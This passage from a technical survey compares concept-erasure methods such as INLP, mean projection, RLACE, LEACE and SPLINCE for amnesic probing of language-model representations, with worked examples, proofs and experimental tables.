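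It is harder to define a "clean" model for word prediction. Kumar and colleagues could, at least in principle, separate a tweet's sentiment from its author's race, but a word is much harder to separate from its part of speech, because any information that points to "the" also points to a determiner. The experiments on clean classifiers therefore show that INLP can produce false positives, but not how much of BERT's drop was spurious.

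## What linear removal leaves behind

INLP can remove information the model needs and still leave the property in the representation, in a form that linear classifiers can't read. Any eraser that aims only at linear guarding, including mean projection, RLACE and LEACE, can also leave the property behind in such a form.

### A property hidden in a product

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Each is +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally likely, and the property z is their product.

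| x₁ | x₂ | z | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Both classes have the same mean, (0, 0), and equal class means are the condition for linear guarding that LEACE is based on. Mean projection and LEACE would therefore leave these points unchanged. INLP with logistic regression would stop before its first projection, because the best weights are zero and the probe does no better than guessing.

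Yet z is fully present, and two artificial neurons can extract it. One outputs x₁ + x₂ when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The other does the same for −(x₁ + x₂). Their outputs add up to 2 when z is +1 and to 0 when z is −1, so a linear probe on their outputs recovers z perfectly.

The example also shows that the term "linearly guarded" is ambiguous. A rule that answers +1 when x₁ + x₂ is above 1, and −1 otherwise, gets three of the four points right. Equal class means guarantee only that no linear predictor has a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. A threshold rule can still be more accurate than a constant guess. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define guarding both by loss and by accuracy and point out that the two can give different results. For example, a classifier that always gives the correct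 label a probability barely above one half has perfect accuracy, but its loss is almost as high as that of a coin toss.

### How much survives in practice

After INLP, a small neural network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on GloVe vectors still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report 81.6% after mean projection. After RLACE, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two nonlinear classifiers scored above 90%: a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and an SVM with a kernel that allows curved boundaries. Guessing would score only about 50%. The classifiers differed between experiments, so gaps of a few points between methods mean little.

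He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a similar gap in image models. They used LEACE to remove facial attributes from four models' representations of celebrity photographs. They then measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random example with the attribute above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On new photographs, averaged over 85 pairs of attributes, linear classifiers reached 0.538 to 0.554 and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

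A linear probe trained and tested on the photographs used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5 every time. As He and colleagues stress, this result follows from LEACE's construction and doesn't show how well the erasure works on new data. In amnesic probing, the second round of probing should therefore use words that were not used to fit the eraser, and it should include a nonlinear probe if the aim is to show that the property is gone.

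### Recovery in BERT's later layers

A network's layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to recover information that linear probes can no longer detect. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing a property from one layer of BERT, running the remaining layers, and training new probes on each of them.

In the non-masked setting, coarse part of speech largely reappeared in later layers after it was removed at any of the first seven. Probes on those later layers scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points below their accuracy in the unedited model, compared with 16.57 to 46.39 points below after removal at higher layers.

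The masked setting showed the opposite pattern, with less recovery after removal from the lower layers than from the upper ones. After removal at layer 2, probes on later layers scored between 32.7%, about one point above the majority baseline, and 42.1%. Named-entity labels were also harder to recover after removal from lower layers. The start of a phrase was harder to recover after removal from the upper layers, and the end of a phrase was easiest to recover after removal from the middle layers. Elazar and colleagues do not explain these differences. INLP may cause some of the lasting loss by also removing information that later layers would need to rebuild the property.

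Later layers could restore the information in at least two ways. They may convert a nonlinear trace in a word's own representation into a linear one, as the two neurons do in the four-point example. They may also recover the property from other positions, since a word that follows "the" is probably a noun or an adjective. Elazar and colleagues left BERT's special tokens unedited, such as the one that marks the end of a sentence, and these tokens may also carry information about the sentence. The probing results don't show how much each route contributed.

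Even a perfect nonlinear eraser would leave the second route open if it edited each representation separately. An edited vector might contain nothing about a word's part of speech, but the neighbouring vectors together could still reveal it.

### What a null result means

Suppose a model's task is to report z in the four-point example, and it does so using the two neurons. Mean projection and LEACE change nothing, so the model's accuracy stays at 100%. A researcher who mistook linear guarding for complete removal would conclude that the model doesn't use z, even though its answers depend only on z.

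An unchanged score after linear removal therefore has at least three explanations. The model may not use the property, it may use a nonlinear trace of it, or later layers may rebuild it. The result supports the narrower conclusion that the rest of the model can do without the linearly readable information at that point.

Elazar and colleagues trained probes on the later layers, which can test whether those layers rebuild the removed property. If the probes can recover the property, the null result is weak evidence about whether BERT uses it.

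Leftover traces of a property are less of a problem when accuracy falls. They can make the drop smaller than complete removal would, which understates the model's use of the property, but they can't cause a drop. Collateral damage to other information can lower accuracy too, which overstates the model's use of the property. Both errors can occur in the same experiment, and the size of the drop doesn't show which error is larger.

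### When linear removal is enough

Linear removal protects best when a linear layer directly follows the edit. Each of that layer's outputs is a weighted sum of the representation's numbers, so if the classes have equal means in the representation, they also have equal means in every output. This is why Ravfogel and colleagues, in the INLP and RLACE papers, recommend passing the edited vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

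With two possible answers, a linear classifier's decision depends only on whether one score passes a threshold, so predicting the property from that decision amounts to using a linear threshold rule on the representation. If no such rule can predict the property, the decision can't reveal it either. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a version of this and also limit how much the decision can reveal when guarding is imperfect. If the two classes of the property are equally common and no linear classifier beats guessing by more than ε, the frequencies of the two answers differ between the classes by at most 4ε in total. Equal class means don't guarantee this condition, as the 75% rule for the four points shows.

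The argument fails for classifiers with more than two possible answers. These usually apply the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Because softmax is nonlinear, the final prediction can reveal a property even when the average of each score does not.

The four points show how. Imagine a vocabulary of four words with these scores:

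- A: 3(x₁ + x₂)
- B: 3(−x₁ + x₂)
- C: 3(−x₁ − x₂)
- D: 3(x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 1) the scores are 6, 0, −6 and 0, and softmax gives A a probability of about 99.5%. Each of the other points likewise has its own most probable word. The model predicts A or C whenever z is +1, and B or D whenever z is −1, so its prediction determines z. But each word's average score is 0 in both classes.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT representations of short biographies, after using RLACE to remove the subject's gender. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked little about gender. But when the researchers trained softmax classifiers specifically to leak it, four to eight possible answers were enough to recover almost all of the information.

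BERT's output layer chooses among about 30,000 tokens, so it has ample room for such a leak. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore argue that earlier work, including the original amnesic probing paper, was flawed in assuming that an output layer can't recover a guarded property because it is linear. How much BERT's own output layer leaks is a separate question, because its weights were trained on unedited representations and not to exploit what an eraser leaves behind.

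If more nonlinear layers follow the edit, even the guarantee of equal average scores no longer holds, because one such layer can make the property linearly readable again. The case for linear erasure then depends on how networks store information. *LEACE* cites evidence that networks often encode features in linear subspaces, and suggests that nonlinear methods may therefore be unnecessary. That is plausible for many properties, but the recovery results for BERT show why each experiment needs to check whether it holds.

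### Attempts at nonlinear removal

Elazar and colleagues wrote that nonlinear erasers could replace INLP in their method once they became available. An early approach used kernels, which let a linear method work with extra features computed from the original numbers, such as their products. In the four-point example, adding the product x₁x₂ as a feature makes z linearly readable, so an eraser can find it. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that this approach removed gender reasonably well when the classifier used the same kernel as the eraser. Other nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender, because a different kernel, or the same kernel with different settings, computes different features.

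*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect a property from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. Erasing a property is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case a representation could contain the property in encrypted form. This is a weaker objection to amnesic probing than to privacy protection, because a model can't use a property it can't decrypt. For amnesic probing, erasure only has to stop the rest of that model from using the property.

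#### Erasers that use the true label

Knowing each word's true label allows a smaller edit, but it can make the property easier to recover. EleutherAI, which led the work on LEACE, warned of this in its own variant, Oracle LEACE. When two classes are equally common, Oracle LEACE moves every vector towards the other class by half the difference between the class means.

Suppose the representation is a single number that is 0 or 4, equally often, when the property is present, and 0 or 2 when it is absent. The class means are 2 and 1. The value 0 occurs in both classes, so the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time. The edit subtracts 0.5 from the first class and adds 0.5 to the second, which gives −0.5 or 3.5 when the property is present and 0.5 or 2.5 when it is absent. Both means are now 1.5, but each value occurs in only one class, so a nonlinear classifier can be right every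 time.

In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained on such data often detected the property better than networks trained on the original data. He and colleagues saw a related effect in chest X-rays, using an eraser that also needs the true label. After the eraser removed information about whether a patient had a chest tube, a small neural network distinguished patients with and without tubes better than before. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the network's AUROC rose by between 0.066 and 0.142.

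Ordinary LEACE applies the same function to every vector without using the label, so it can't add information about the property. EleutherAI considers the oracle version, which does use the label, most useful for frozen models, which can't adapt to the traces it leaves. Amnesic probing usually keeps the model frozen, but the restored-label control retrains the output layer.

#### Matching whole distributions

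Later erasure methods are designed to match more than the class means. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that gives the classes similar distributions. In the four-point example, keeping only x₁ would achieve this, since x₁ is +1 half the time in each class. The paper calls nonlinear erasure largely an open problem, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that earlier general methods could guarantee neither complete removal nor the best possible preservation of everything else.

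Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove nonlinear dependence gradually and track how much useful information is lost. Their eraser, Obliviator, achieved a better trade-off between erasure and information loss than earlier methods. It did less damage to the representations of more capable models, which separate properties more cleanly.

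Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that Obliviator can be hard to use on a running model because its output may have a different number of dimensions from the original, so the next layer may not accept it. Their eraser edits the original vector in small steps. It trains a nonlinear probe, finds the direction that most changes the probe's prediction, and keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby natural representations vary. It retrains the probe every eight rounds, since a new probe may find traces that the old one missed. They tested it in 119 settings, including 13 language models. The best version, which first runs LEACE and a correction for differences in covariance, removed more than Obliviator under the same limits on damage to other properties.

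*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives the strongest theoretical result. Its method trains an encoder that turns each representation into a code, and a decoder that reconstructs the representation from the code and the true label. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between the code and the property. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the property, then no classifier can recover the property from the code, and no other independent code keeps more information about the original representation. On the biography data, the method kept more information about professions for a given amount of gender leakage than Obliviator did, even when Obliviator had access to the profession labels.

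The proof describes an ideal that training may not reach. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the property, but a word is clearly not independent of its part of speech.

#### What complete removal would cost

Even a better eraser would not always show whether a model uses a property. An eraser that completely removes z from the four points can keep x₁ or x₂ but not both, because together they determine z. Both choices satisfy the conditions of Simai and colleagues' theorem. If the eraser keeps x₁, the accuracy of a model that uses only x₂ falls from 100% to 50%, even though the model never used z.

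Completely removing part of speech from BERT's last layer would unavoidably cause a large drop in word-prediction accuracy. Every predicted word implies a part of speech. If the edited vector contained no information about the true one, the implied part of speech could be right at most 31.76% of the time, the majority baseline for coarse labels. If each word had only one possible part of speech, word accuracy couldn't exceed that either, down from 94% with the word visible and 57% with it hidden. Words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, would raise the limit somewhat. But the drop would follow from the overlap between words and their parts of speech, however BERT makes its predictions. Linear removal imposes no such limit, because a softmax layer can still predict words with the right part of speech.

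## Mean projection, RLACE and LEACE

INLP takes the directions it removes from a series of probes, and many of these directions turn out to be unnecessary. Mean projection, RLACE and LEACE are also designed to make a property linearly guarded, but by removing as few directions as possible. One direction is enough for a property with two values because, as *LEACE* explains, linear guarding depends only on the mean representation of each class.

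### Why class means settle the question

A property is linearly guarded if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of it has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This is true exactly when every class has the same mean representation.

Suppose first that the class means are equal, and take any linear predictor with scores Wx + b.

1. The loss is convex, so the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. (This is Jensen's inequality: the average of a bowl-shaped function is never below its value at the average.)

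2. The scores are linear, so a class's average score is W times its mean, plus b.

3. The means are equal, so every class has the same average scores.

4. A predictor that always outputs those scores is a constant guess, and its loss is no higher than that of the original predictor.

The proof in the other direction starts from a constant prediction and assumes that no linear predictor has a lower cross-entropy loss than it does. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training classifiers.

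1. The best constant guess gives each class i a probability equal to its frequency, pᵢ. All its weights are zero.

2. Since no linear predictor does better, a small change to any weight cannot lower the loss. The slope of the loss is therefore zero for every weight.

3. For the weights of class i, the slope is the average of (pᵢ − tᵢ)x, where tᵢ is 1 for examples in class i and 0 for all others. This average equals pᵢ(μ − μᵢ), where μ is the overall mean and μᵢ the mean of class i.

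4. Since pᵢ is not zero, μᵢ must equal μ for every class.

The covariance between x and tᵢ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which is pᵢμᵢ − pᵢμ = pᵢ(μᵢ − μ). This is the slope from step 3 with its sign reversed, so the covariance is zero exactly when the slope is.

These covariances form the columns of a matrix C. An edit that turns x into Px + b turns C into PC, so it guards the property exactly when PC = 0, meaning that P sends every column of C to zero. The condition doesn't otherwise constrain P. For k classes, the columns span at most k − 1 dimensions because they add up to zero.

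### Mean projection

For a property with two classes, Haghighatkhah and colleagues subtract one class's mean from the other's and project out the resulting direction. This makes the two means equal, so the property is linearly guarded after one step. With more than two classes, the method projects out the differences between one class's mean and each of the others. As with INLP, it should remove these directions together as one subspace rather than one at a time.

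Mean projection requires only one average per class and no training. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues used it to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier still identified people's professions with 75.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% after INLP. The gap between how often the classifier was right for men and for women was slightly larger, at 0.083 compared with 0.065 after INLP.

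Mean projection is sensitive to outliers because a few extreme points can move a mean a long way. Suppose class A has nine points at (1, 0) and one outlier at (1, 20), and class B has ten points at (−1, 0). The means are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), so mean projection removes the direction (1, 1). The ordinary points of class A move to (0.5, −0.5), those of class B move to (−0.5, 0.5), and the outlier moves to (−9.5, 9.5). The means are now equal, but a linear classifier can still label 19 of the 20 points correctly.

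LEACE would do no better here, because it must also remove the direction (1, 1), and what is left separates the same 19 points. The example relies on the difference between guarding by loss and guarding by accuracy.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose replacing the mean with the Tukey median, a centre point that outliers barely affect. The depth of a point is the smallest number of data points on one side of any line through it (a hyperplane, in higher dimensions), and the Tukey median is the deepest point. In the example, the medians are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Removing the direction between them puts 19 of the 20 points in the same place, and the best linear classifier then gets only 11 right.

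They prove that the number of errors after this projection is at least the smaller of the two medians' depths. They cite an older theorem that a median of n points in d dimensions has a depth of at least n/(d + 1). This guarantee is weak in high dimensions. For two classes of 7,500 words each, with 300 numbers per word, it is only 25 errors. The exact median also takes a great deal of computation at that size, so they recommend ordinary mean projection in practice.

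### RLACE

RLACE, by Ravfogel and colleagues, treats erasure as a game between a linear classifier and a projection. The user first chooses k, the number of directions to remove. Training then looks for

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

where θ is the classifier's weights and P ranges over the orthogonal projections that remove k directions. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss and P to raise it. Ravfogel and colleagues advise using the smallest k that brings the loss to its maximum.

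Orthogonal projections are awkward to search because they do not form a convex set, meaning that the average of two projections is usually not a projection. In two dimensions, for example, averaging "remove the first number" with "remove the second number" gives a matrix that halves both numbers, which is not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger, convex set called the Fantope, which contains all such averages. The Fantope consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its own axes) lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total.

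In each round of training, the algorithm adjusts θ, adjusts P, and then moves P back to the nearest point of the Fantope by shifting its eigenvalues and clipping them to the range from 0 to 1. After the last round, it turns P into a true projection by keeping the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

RLACE takes much more computation than taking averages. On GloVe vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 50,000 rounds. They regularly trained a new classifier against the current P, and kept the P that gave this classifier the highest loss. These checks were needed because training did not converge smoothly, and alternating updates are not guaranteed to find the solution. In their experiments, every run did reach a good projection at some point.

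For a property with two values, the equal-means theorem gives the solution that this training searches for. No projection can raise the best classifier's loss above that of a constant guess. With k = 1, the only projection that reaches this maximum on the training data is the one that removes the difference between the class means. A fully converged RLACE would therefore match mean projection. Ravfogel and colleagues derived this solution for linear regression but had no formula for classification.

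#### Gender in biographies

RLACE showed its clearest advantage over INLP on web biographies labelled with gender and profession. Ravfogel and colleagues took BERT's last-layer representation of the special token at the start of each text, reduced it to 300 numbers, removed gender, and retrained a linear classifier for profession. The table's last column measures the gap between men and women in how often the classifier gets their profession right, combined over all professions.

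| Eraser | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32 | 79.14 | 0.145 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.48 | 78.86 | 0.109 |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.77 | 77.28 | 0.102 |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98 | 79.09 | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21 | 71.94 | 0.099 |
| Majority guess | | 53.52 | 30.00 | |

Removing one RLACE direction lowered gender accuracy to the majority level and profession accuracy by 0.28 points. Removing INLP's first direction hardly affected gender accuracy. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to reach that level, which lowered profession accuracy by 7.2 points. Almost all of that loss was avoidable, since removing a single direction was enough.

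The size of the loss depended on the model. After Ravfogel and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT to predict professions, removing 100 directions with INLP lowered profession accuracy only from 85.12% to 84.98%. Amnesic probing normally studies a model without fine-tuning, so the larger loss is more relevant to it.

*LEACE* reports a similar experiment. LEACE removed one direction and brought gender accuracy to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was about 100 times as fast as RLACE. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and refitting the profession classifier raised it to 78.1%. The gender gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after the refitting.

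### LEACE

Mean projection and RLACE both use orthogonal projections. LEACE drops that restriction and asks for the smallest edit of the form Px + b that satisfies PC = 0, where "smallest" refers to the average squared distance between the original and edited representations. The solution is a formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean representation and W is a whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the representations' covariance matrix. Whitening rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of WC, the directions that covary with the property after whitening.

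The formula centres the representation, whitens it, picks out the part that covaries with the property, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it. Subtracting μ first keeps the average representation unchanged. Plain mean projection usually shifts the average unless the user centres the data first.

#### The two-signal example

The earlier example, h = (z + e, e) with property z and unrelated signal e, shows each step at work. Whitening turns h into

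z (2, −1)/√5 + e (1, 2)/√5

Whitening makes the directions of z and e perpendicular, so an orthogonal projection can remove z without changing e. This leaves e (1, 2)/√5, and undoing the whitening gives (e, e).

Mean projection works in the original space, where the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so it removes the first number and leaves (0, e). RLACE with k = 1 has the same solution. INLP needed two rounds, which removed both numbers.

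| z | e | Original | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Mean projection and LEACE avoid the false positive from INLP. A model that reads only the second number, and so never uses z, falls to 50% accuracy after INLP but stays at 100% after either of the other two methods. A frozen layer that reads the first number receives a constant 0 after mean projection, but still receives e after LEACE.

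#### Why the best projection is oblique

An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but LEACE can change the data less because it also chooses the subspace. The condition PC = 0 fixes only which directions P must send to zero, not where the edited points end up. In the example, mean projection moves every point horizontally to the vertical axis, where the first number is 0. LEACE also moves the points horizontally but stops at the diagonal, which is closer on average. A projection that meets its target subspace at a slant is called oblique.

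LEACE can stop early because the second number helps to predict the first. The original first number is z + e, and with z gone, the best estimate of it is e. The general proof uses the same idea. Any number in the representation is a weighted sum of whitened components, which are uncorrelated. The edit has to drop the components that covary with the property. Changing the weight of any other component would add to the error, so the best edit leaves those weights unchanged.

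For a property with two values, the formula can be rewritten in a way that shows how LEACE relates to the other erasers. Let s be the covariance direction, which is the direction between the class means, and let w be the direction of the best regression weights. LEACE gives

r(x) = x − s (w·(x − μ)) / (w·s)

LEACE measures how much of the property z is present along w and subtracts that amount along s. Mean projection uses s for both steps, and INLP with a regression probe uses w for both. In the example, w is (1, −1) and s is (1, 0). The probe's direction, w, is correct for measuring z but not for subtracting it, and INLP uses it for both.

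If the data are centred and white, w and s coincide and LEACE becomes an orthogonal projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves this for the common practice of projecting out a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's representations to change its behaviour.

The edit can be even smaller if r no longer has to take the form Px + b. EleutherAI derived a formula for this free-form version, which replaces the linear measurement along w with the exact probability of each label given the representation. Those probabilities are hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network to estimate them, which is more complicated than applying a formula.

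### Where LEACE's guarantee stops

Oblique projections can make vectors longer. In the example, LEACE moved (0, −1) to (−1, −1), which is 1.41 times as long. *LEACE* reports that editing every layer of some language models made the vectors at certain layers grow until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. The paper solves this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection until the total variance is no larger than before. The blend still guards the property, since PC = 0 holds for any mixture of two matrices that satisfy it.

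The class means are equal only on the data used to fit the eraser. According to He and colleagues, if the original signal was strong, the squared difference that remains on new data is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples. For BERT-base and 100,000 tokens, this ratio is below 0.01. Rare labels are a bigger concern, because a mean estimated from a hundred words in 768 dimensions is mostly noise.

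The condition PC = 0 also has no threshold, so a direction is removed even if its covariance with the property is tiny. In a case from *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), the property to erase is a vector with as many numbers as the representation. C is then invertible, and the only matrix P that satisfies PC = 0 is zero, even though some of the covariances are small. Erasing word identity from BERT would almost certainly have the same result, because the means of 30,000 words would span all 768 dimensions and only the overall average would be left.

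The guarantee also doesn't extend to later layers. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, LEACE removed the linear trace of how far a galaxy extends across an image. After one attention step, the part of a layer that combines information from different positions, probes could recover the property almost as well as without the edit.

Another concern is whether an erased property means anything. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only on a disease-detection dataset, where a symptom can be absent. It leaves out properties such as gender and occupation on the grounds that LEACE assumes a value of 0 means absence. The formula makes no such assumption, since swapping the two labels gives the same eraser, but the worry about interpretation is reasonable. A representation halfway between singular and plural corresponds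 to no ordinary English noun, and a model's response to it may be partly due to the input being unfamiliar.

### When the property is correlated with the task

None of these erasers can protect a task that correlates with the property. Suppose a task label y and a property z are each +1 or −1, equally often, and agree on 80% of examples. The representation stores them in separate coordinates, h = (y, z). This is the best case for an eraser, because deleting the second coordinate would remove z and leave y untouched.

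However, deleting the second number does not guard the property, because y predicts z. The covariance of h with z is (0.6, 1), so every exact linear eraser must send that direction to zero. Only the combination y − 0.6z can remain, and LEACE returns (y − 0.6z, 0).

| y | z | Share of examples | First number before | First number after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
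| −1 | +1 | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

A model that outputs the sign of the first number, without using z, still gets every answer right, but in 80% of cases its signal has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. This matters because real representations are noisy. If the first number contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 83.0%. Someone running an amnesic probing experiment would wrongly attribute this 15-point drop to the model's use of z.

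(The earlier limit of 70% for this level of agreement assumed that no linear classifier could beat guessing in accuracy. Equal means do not guarantee this, which is why the noise-free model can still score 100%.)

The loss falls on the examples that follow the correlation. He and colleagues measured it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the property was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. Almost three-quarters of this loss came from comparing patients who differed in both diagnosis and whether they had a tube. The AUROC of a small neural network fell by only 0.021, so most of the diagnostic information was still present in a nonlinear form.

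On celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were weakly associated, the part of the loss from such comparisons averaged between 0.011 and 0.014. A researcher can therefore get a rough idea of the problem in advance by checking how strongly the property and the task are associated.

#### Leakage within task classes

The table also shows that guarding the property across the whole dataset has made the model's input depend on it within each task class. Among the examples with y = +1, the first number was 1 for both values of z before the edit, and is now 0.4 when z is +1 and 1.6 when z is −1.

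He and colleagues proved that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable for a two-valued task and property. The total covariance between a representation and the property is the covariance within the task classes plus a second term, the difference between the classes' mean representations multiplied by the strength of the association between task and property. If the task is still linearly readable and the association is not zero, the second term is not zero. The total can then be zero only if the covariance within the classes cancels that term, so the property must remain linearly readable within at least one class.

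They offer an alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes the covariance within each task class and leaves the covariance that follows from the association. On the X-rays, it lowered the linear classifier's AUROC only to 0.865. Against an attacker who already knew the diagnosis, TC-LEACE hid the tube about as well as LEACE did, but neither hid it well. The attacker's AUROC fell from 0.870 to 0.767 after TC-LEACE and to 0.771 after LEACE.

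TC-LEACE suits data sharing, where the recipient is allowed to know the task label, but it does not fix amnesic probing. When the task is to predict a word, each task class is a word. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so there is hardly any covariance within the classes to remove, and TC-LEACE would leave the representations almost unchanged.

#### Preserving the task's covariance with SPLINCE

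SPLINCE (Holstege and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition to PC = 0. It also requires PD = D, where the columns of D are the covariances between the representation and the task label. Among the projections that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE picks the one that changes the representation least on average. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that this is stricter than preserving the overall size of the task's covariance, because its direction must also stay the same.

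In the example, SPLINCE also leaves y − 0.6z, but spreads it over both numbers. The first number becomes (y − 0.6z)/0.64, which is 0.625 when the labels agree and 2.5 when they do not. SPLINCE has only rescaled the task signal, which the correlation still distorts. He and colleagues found that linear classifiers retrained on the X-rays after SPLINCE and after LEACE performed almost identically, as expected because both erasers remove the same direction. Their AUROCs differed by at most 0.009.

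SPLINCE can still help when the next layer is frozen. Holstege and colleagues tested it on the last layer of three Llama models, using prompts about people in various professions. They estimated how strongly the choice between "he" and "she" depended on stereotypes (as with "plumber") and on facts (as with "waitress"). Each figure is the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a profession's score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

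| Model | Eraser | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both erasers removed most of the reliance on stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the reliance on facts. After the SPLINCE edit, Llama 2 relied on facts more than it had before. That may be welcome in a system meant to be fair, but an amnesic probing experiment needs everything except the erased property to stay the same. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE can distort representations considerably and sometimes fails in middle layers.

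For word prediction, SPLINCE usually has no solution. If each word had one part of speech, the covariance for "noun" would be the sum of the covariances for all the nouns. The directions SPLINCE must delete would then lie in the span of those it must preserve. Words with several parts of speech reduce this conflict only slightly.

### Measured completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues tested how several erasure methods perform on a real model, which theoretical guarantees do not establish. They scored each method for completeness and selectivity on BERT's last layer, using sentences with a hidden verb. The target property was whether the subject was singular or plural. To measure selectivity, they checked whether the edit affected information about another noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity,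 which is low whenever either one is low. The table shows each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Swaps its value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes each representation to the other side of the probes' decision boundaries, turning singular into plural. RLACE did no better than INLP here, although it had done better on the biographies.

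The low completeness scores do not show that two-thirds of the information survived. For a removal method, the score compares a validation probe's probabilities with an even split and ignores the true label. If a probe gave 90% to "singular" for a random half of the edited words and 90% to "plural" for the rest, completeness would be only 0.2, even though the predictions would contain no information about the words' actual number. The validation probes were also trained only on unedited representations. Canby and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the low scores, since an edited vector with no grammatical number is unlike anything in the training data.

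A retrained probe is therefore the better test of removal. Canby and colleagues' scores measure whether a probe trained on ordinary representations gives neutral predictions on edited ones, which also matters for a frozen model. They did not test mean projection or LEACE. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores on Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M, but its main comparison covers only methods that swap a property's value, so it also leaves out mean projection and LEACE.

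### Choosing an eraser

LEACE is the best default for amnesic probing because it achieves linear guarding with the smallest edit, needs no training, and leaves the mean representation unchanged. Mean projection is a useful second test. It removes the same directions as LEACE and differs only in where the edited points end up, so if the two give very different results in a frozen model, part of the damage comes from the form of the edit rather than the loss of the property. RLACE is still useful when a property has many labels and the user wants to remove fewer than k − 1 directions, where k is the number of labels, because it searches for the directions whose removal most harms linear prediction of the property.

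| Eraser | Guarantee on the fitting data | Cost | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Disables every probe it trained | Many rounds of training | Removes surplus directions | Reproducing older results |
| Mean projection | Equal class means | One average per class | Outliers; larger edit than LEACE | Cross-checking LEACE |
| RLACE | None for classification, because training may not converge | Tens of thousands of training steps | Slow and uneven training | Removing a limited number of directions |
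| LEACE | Equal class means with the smallest edit of the form Px + b | Class means and one covariance matrix | Can lengthen vectors | Amnesic probing of a frozen model |
| SPLINCE | Equal class means and unchanged task covariance | As LEACE, plus task labels | Can distort strongly; fails if the task determines the property | Reducing bias while protecting another task |
| TC-LEACE | Equal class means within each task class | As LEACE, plus task labels | Leaves the property readable across the whole dataset | Sharing data for one permitted task |

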